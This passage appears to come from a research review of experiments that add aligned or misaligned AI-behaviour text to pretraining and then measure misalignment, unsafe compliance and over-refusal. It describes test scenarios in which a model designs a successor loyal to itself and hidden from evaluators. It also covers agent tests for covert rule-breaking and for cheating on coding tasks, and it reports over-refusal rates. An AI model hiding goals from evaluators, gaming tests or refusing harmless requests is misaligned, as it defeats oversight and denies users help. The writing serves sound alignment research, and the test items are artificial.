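| Experiment | Few-shot prompting | Sample-efficiency curve | Token-distribution shift | Win rate | Rule-checked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | Exam questions only | No | No | No | No |
| *FineInstructions* | No | No | No | Yes, without tuning | No |
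| Akter and colleagues | Exam and maths questions only | One doubling, for the baseline only | No | No | IFEval, after SFT |
| Levine and colleagues | Python functions only | No | No | No; a judge's grade for tuned talkie alone | No |

None of these studies measured token-distribution shift, tested its models with a short assistant prompt such as URIAL, or plotted a full learning curve for each arm. The evidence that instruction data in pretraining makes a model easier to align therefore comes mostly from indirect measures, such as exam scores or the quality of answers from untuned models.

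Some of the missing measurements would require no new pretraining. Index-1.9B and Index-1.9B-Pure are both public, so anyone could tune both on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and compute all five measures. With only one model of each kind, a small gap would prove little. But if Pure needed ten times as many examples as the other model to follow instructions equally well, or if it needed no more, the result would be the most direct evidence so far.

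## Pretraining experiments that change what the text says about AI

Many of the test questions that Tice and colleagues wrote end with the line "Respond with a single letter." In one, the model is designing its successor. Option A gives the successor the developers' goals, while option B makes it loyal to the current model's values and hides this from evaluators. A model that replies "B" has followed the instruction, so a rule-checking program would pass it.

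Tice and colleagues trained eleven versions of one model that differed only in what their pretraining text said about AI, and then tuned them all in the same way. The share of misaligned choices ranged from 11% to 48%, while scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, ranged only from 59% to 65%. Measuring only instruction following would therefore miss nearly all of the difference in misalignment between the versions.

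Researchers can use such questions to estimate a base model's alignment prior, meaning how likely it is to behave well or badly in a role that the prompt assigns. With two options per question, a simple estimate for a role c is

m(c) = (number of scenarios in which the model, acting as c, picks the misaligned option) / (number of scenarios).

The role matters because a base model can predict different behaviour for "an AI assistant" than for the villain of a film. After tuning, the same questions measure the assistant's disposition, which combines the prior with whatever tuning changed.

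### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The ordinary arm kept all the web text, including documents about AI. For the filtered arm, the team used a keyword list to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace them. Two more arms kept all the web text and added about 1% of synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, that show an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chooses well in one arm's documents, with an explanation of why, and badly in the other's.

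Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions. Of these, 2,671 draw on essays, blogs and podcasts about AI safety, and each has around 2,800 matching documents of either kind. The other 1,503 draw on a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new scenarios. Midtraining included multiple-choice questions in every arm, serving the same purpose as the equal preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. The team then applied SFT and DPO with Olmo 3's data.

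These are the percentages of misaligned choices. The tuned models had the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

| Pretraining text | Article questions: base | Article questions: tuned | Textbook questions: base | Textbook questions: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
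| Aligned documents added | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The aligned documents lowered the rate by about 35 points before tuning and 29 points after, and the effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions. The standard errors are 2 points or less, but they cover only variation between eight versions of each prompt. Each model cost about $35,000, so the team could not afford repeated runs. Still, a 29-point gap is probably too large to be run-to-run noise.

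The result for the arm with misaligned documents is harder to explain. If models simply learn to behave the way AIs behave in their training text, this arm should have finished worst. Its base model was 6 points worse than the ordinary one on the article questions and no worse on the textbook questions, but after tuning it was 14 to 20 points better. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for some of their training dynamics. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad examples harm, at least when the documents are present throughout pretraining.

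The tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without these documents, picked the misaligned option on 13.6% of the article questions under the same system prompt, close to the best arm's 12.4%. It is a more capable model, and its developers also used reinforcement learning. Adding aligned documents is therefore probably not the only way to get a low rate on this test.

### Adding the documents late

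The team also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These are the results on the article questions:

| Documents and when they were added | Synthetic tokens | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
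| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Adding the documents later in training had a larger effect on the base model, but less of that effect survived tuning. With aligned documents throughout, the tuned model kept about 81% of the base model's advantage over the ordinary arm. It kept 54% when the documents came only in midtraining and 61% when they came afterwards. These shares are approximate because the base and tuned tests use slightly different prompts. The latest insertion gave the best result in base models, but after tuning, including the documents throughout was best by a small margin.

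Even so, late insertion worked well with about a tenth of the synthetic text, and a developer can apply it to an existing base model. The comparison can't separate the effects of timing and quantity, because the arms with synthetic documents throughout pretraining also had eleven times as many synthetic tokens.

### Further tuning on harmless data

Some researchers think tuning only covers up what a model learned in pretraining, and that further training on something unrelated would uncover it. They call this tendency to revert "alignment elasticity."

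An early version of the study seemed to confirm it. After training on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, the ordinary arm and the arm with misaligned documents returned to the rates of their base models, while the filtered and aligned arms stayed where they were or improved. But when Tice and colleagues repeated the test with about 730 million tokens and a slightly different mixture, all the arms roughly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. The team concluded that the earlier pattern was mostly noise.

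So this study gives no evidence that models revert under harmless tuning. It does show that a model with a low rate of misaligned choices may not resist bad training. All four main arms became broadly misaligned when tuned on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and none consistently held up better than the others.

### Moral reflections inside ordinary documents

The synthetic documents in that study describe how AIs behave. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) instead inserted text written in the assistant's voice into the pretraining data. They compared inserting it early with inserting it late, keeping the amount the same.

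They started with a constitution, a written list of values. Another language model then read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing the relevant articles of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens, and each follows the same marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Tokens in the rest of the document can't attend to the reflection, so the model learns to continue the document as if the reflection weren't there.

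About 10% of documents received a reflection. Half of this text came from documents that a classifier flagged as harmful and half from harmless ones, so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only beside harmful text. The reflections make up 0.55% of the training tokens.

The experiment compared five arms: ordinary text, text without the flagged documents, reflections from the start, reflections only in the final stage, and both. The early and late arms learned from the same tokens at different times. Every arm then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The filtered arm is a weak test of filtering because the classifier that flagged documents was imprecise. Of 975 documents it gave its most severe score, a stronger model rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign.

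Minder and colleagues used three measures. In the first, the model picks which of four options complies with the constitution. The second presents moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, many of which have a risky and a safe choice. The third is unsafe compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils in at least one of five attempts. One of the eight test sets for unsafe compliance uses a different rule.

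| Advantage of reflections from the start | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than the ordinary arm | about 2 points | 18 points |
| Fewer risky choices than the late arm | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Higher score than the late arm on hard constitution questions | about 7 points | 14 points |

A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the method barely affects results on the dilemmas. The effect grew in the larger models, but they also trained on five times as much text, so the growth could come from either model size or the additional text.

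Timing affected unsafe compliance differently, with late reflections working at least as well as early ones. All the arms with reflections complied less often than the two without. When the share of safety examples in SFT varied from 0% to 60%, unsafe compliance fell sharply as soon as there were some safety examples and changed little beyond 5%, while the scores on the constitution and the dilemmas hardly changed at any share. This is close to a sample-efficiency curve for two kinds of disposition. Refusing harmful requests took little tuning, but this tuning did not teach the model to choose well in a dilemma. The safety examples were about harmful requests, so examples built around dilemmas might have done better.

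### Identical tuning can favour one arm

Using the same SFT data for every arm may not make the comparison fair, because the same model wrote both the SFT responses and the reflections, using the same constitution. When Minder and colleagues replaced the SFT responses with the original answers to the same prompts, the early arm's advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. They conclude that tuning has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, which they call persona binding.

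To check for transfer from pretraining, they removed every SFT example that cited a given article of the constitution. The ordinary model then never cited that article, while the model with early reflections still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. This is good evidence of transfer, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

Arms are hard to compare when an arm's advantage depends on SFT data that matches its inserted text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, too, the SFT examples came from data that some of the arms had already been trained on. Running the comparison twice, once with SFT data that resembles the inserted text and once with ordinary SFT data, would show how much of the advantage depends on the match. A developer with a fixed tuning set cares mainly about the result with ordinary data.

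Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Unsafe compliance on one test set rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the arm, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the early arms still did better than the others. Refusals may be easier to lose because safety tuning, as Qi and colleagues found, acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought unsafe compliance back to about 2% in every arm.

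The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to supply the opening words of the answer before scoring the choices. Otherwise, they would have mistaken the models' failure to follow the format for a loss of values.

### Readers' objections to the early results

A preliminary version of this work covered only the 1.7-billion-parameter models and based its case for early insertion on unsafe compliance rates. The early arm's rate averaged 1.7% over five test sets. This was 63% lower than the ordinary arm's rate, which implies that the ordinary arm's rate was about 4.6%.

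Readers asked for error bars and pointed out that neither the early and late arms nor the filtered and ordinary arms seemed to differ significantly. Minder and colleagues added the error bars and agreed that some intervals overlapped, but maintained that the overall result was clear. They also added each arm's rate on its worst test set as another important measure, because a model that is safe on most test sets can still be weak on one. The early arm was clearly ahead on this measure.

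One reader replied that this lead came mostly from a single test set, where the ordinary and early arms both scored 0% and the late and filtered arms about 6%. The ordinary model's 0% leaves no room for improvement, and a rise to 6% could be noise. The researchers agreed that the tests were nearly saturated and said they were looking for better ones.

The full paper supports the readers' view. With more test sets and several attempts per request, early insertion no longer does better than late insertion on unsafe compliance. The evidence for starting early now comes from the constitution questions and the dilemmas, where the gaps are much larger, though each arm is still a single pretraining run.

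A model can also have a low rate of unsafe compliance because it refuses too many requests in general. Among the smaller models, the variants with reflections refused 13.6% to 17.2% of the harmless requests in tests of over-refusal. SafeLM, a model from another team, had a lower rate of unsafe compliance but refused 33.2% of them.

### The same documents in a model like o4-mini

The evidence so far comes from small models with fairly simple tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same quantity of misaligned documents. A third copy received neither set.

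All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models did not differ significantly in general ability.

| Kind of test | Aligned documents compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no added documents |
|---|---|---|
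| Article and textbook questions | Aligned documents better, with a smaller gap on the textbook questions | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five; each kind of document better on one | Both kinds equal or better |
| Agent tests, averaged | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The chat tests covered areas such as deception, compliance with the company's written rules for its models, and concern for people's long-term interests. Models trained on misaligned documents did better on the last of these. The agent tests checked for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution. The aligned arm did best on two of the agent tests and worst on another.

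OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, and that this helps it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the 6.9-billion-parameter arm with misaligned documents throughout pretraining also beat the ordinary arm after tuning. But the arms that received misaligned documents late finished worse than the ordinary arm, which does not fit the idea.

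### Why the results differ

The number of inserted tokens doesn't explain much by itself. Inserting half a billion tokens late in training moved the tuned 6.9-billion-parameter models by 21 to 27 points on the article questions, and OpenAI inserted about two thirds as many, 340 million. But those tokens may have been a much smaller share of its model's training, and the team says that 340 million might be too few. All three of OpenAI's models also made far fewer misaligned choices than the smaller models, which left less room for improvement.

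The effect of pretraining text about AI could grow or shrink with model size. The benefit of early reflections grew between the two sizes that Minder and colleagues tested, while the effects in the larger OpenAI model were weak. But the OpenAI experiment used a different model, tuning and tests, so it can't show that the effect shrinks with size.

The timing of the insertion may have mattered. Reflections inserted late in training had no effect on the dilemma results, and OpenAI also inserted its documents late. Late documents clearly affected the tuned models in the study by Tice and colleagues, but those documents closely matched the test questions, whereas the reflections don't match the dilemmas. Early insertion may therefore matter mainly for behaviour that the inserted text doesn't describe.

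The type of text also matters. Tice and colleagues found fiction about virtuous AIs much less effective than documents built around the test scenarios. They suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that the main reason for the difference may be that the other documents resemble the test questions. Minder and colleagues found that the small model remained close to the ordinary one on the constitution questions when the reflections were written in the third person or replaced with plain summaries.

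Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, because neither of the studies with smaller models used it. In the OpenAI experiment, scores on all but one chat test improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had seen, and this could have masked an earlier difference between the models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are public, so a researcher could test this explanation by giving them the same kind of reasoning training.

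Distance between the inserted text and the test has the most direct support, because the OpenAI team varied it while keeping the models the same. The gap was largest on questions that shared scenarios with the documents, smaller on the textbook questions, and inconsistent or absent on chat and agent tests. The dilemmas are a partial exception, since early reflections changed choices in situations the reflections never described. But the researchers scored the dilemmas by the probability of each written option, partly because their models often hedged or refused when writing freely. All the largest effects in the three studies come from tests in which the model picks from prewritten options. It is still unclear whether the same models would act on those choices.

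### Measuring a change in dispositions

A comparison of two arms should therefore use tests at several distances from the inserted text:

| Distance | Example |
|---|---|
| Same scenarios, written options | Questions from the articles behind the documents |
| New scenarios, written options | Textbook questions or moral dilemmas |
| New scenarios, free replies | Chat tests graded against a rubric |
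| New scenarios, actions | Agent tasks with files and tools |

Let m_A(d, s) be arm A's rate of misaligned behaviour at distance d and training stage s, and define m_B(d, s) in the same way for the arm with the added text. The effect of the text is

E(d, s) = m_A(d, s) − m_B(d, s).

The stages are before tuning, after tuning, and after further harmless tuning. Base models can't complete most agent tasks, so results at that distance exist only for the two later stages. If E is large for the base model on the nearest questions and close to zero everywhere else, the text taught the model how to answer those questions. If E is still large in free replies after further tuning, the text has probably changed a disposition.

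A third arm with neutral documents about AI would help to show whether an effect comes from the examples being aligned or misaligned, or just from their being about AI. In the OpenAI chat tests, misaligned examples did about as well as aligned ones, so comparing only the aligned arm with the arm that had no documents would have wrongly suggested that the examples helped because they were aligned.

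The researcher should also check that the ordinary arm's rate on each test is well above zero, and that every arm can still answer in the required format. Any further harmless tuning should be tried with more than one dataset and in more than one amount, because the apparent reversion in the early version of Tice and colleagues' study disappeared when the team changed both.
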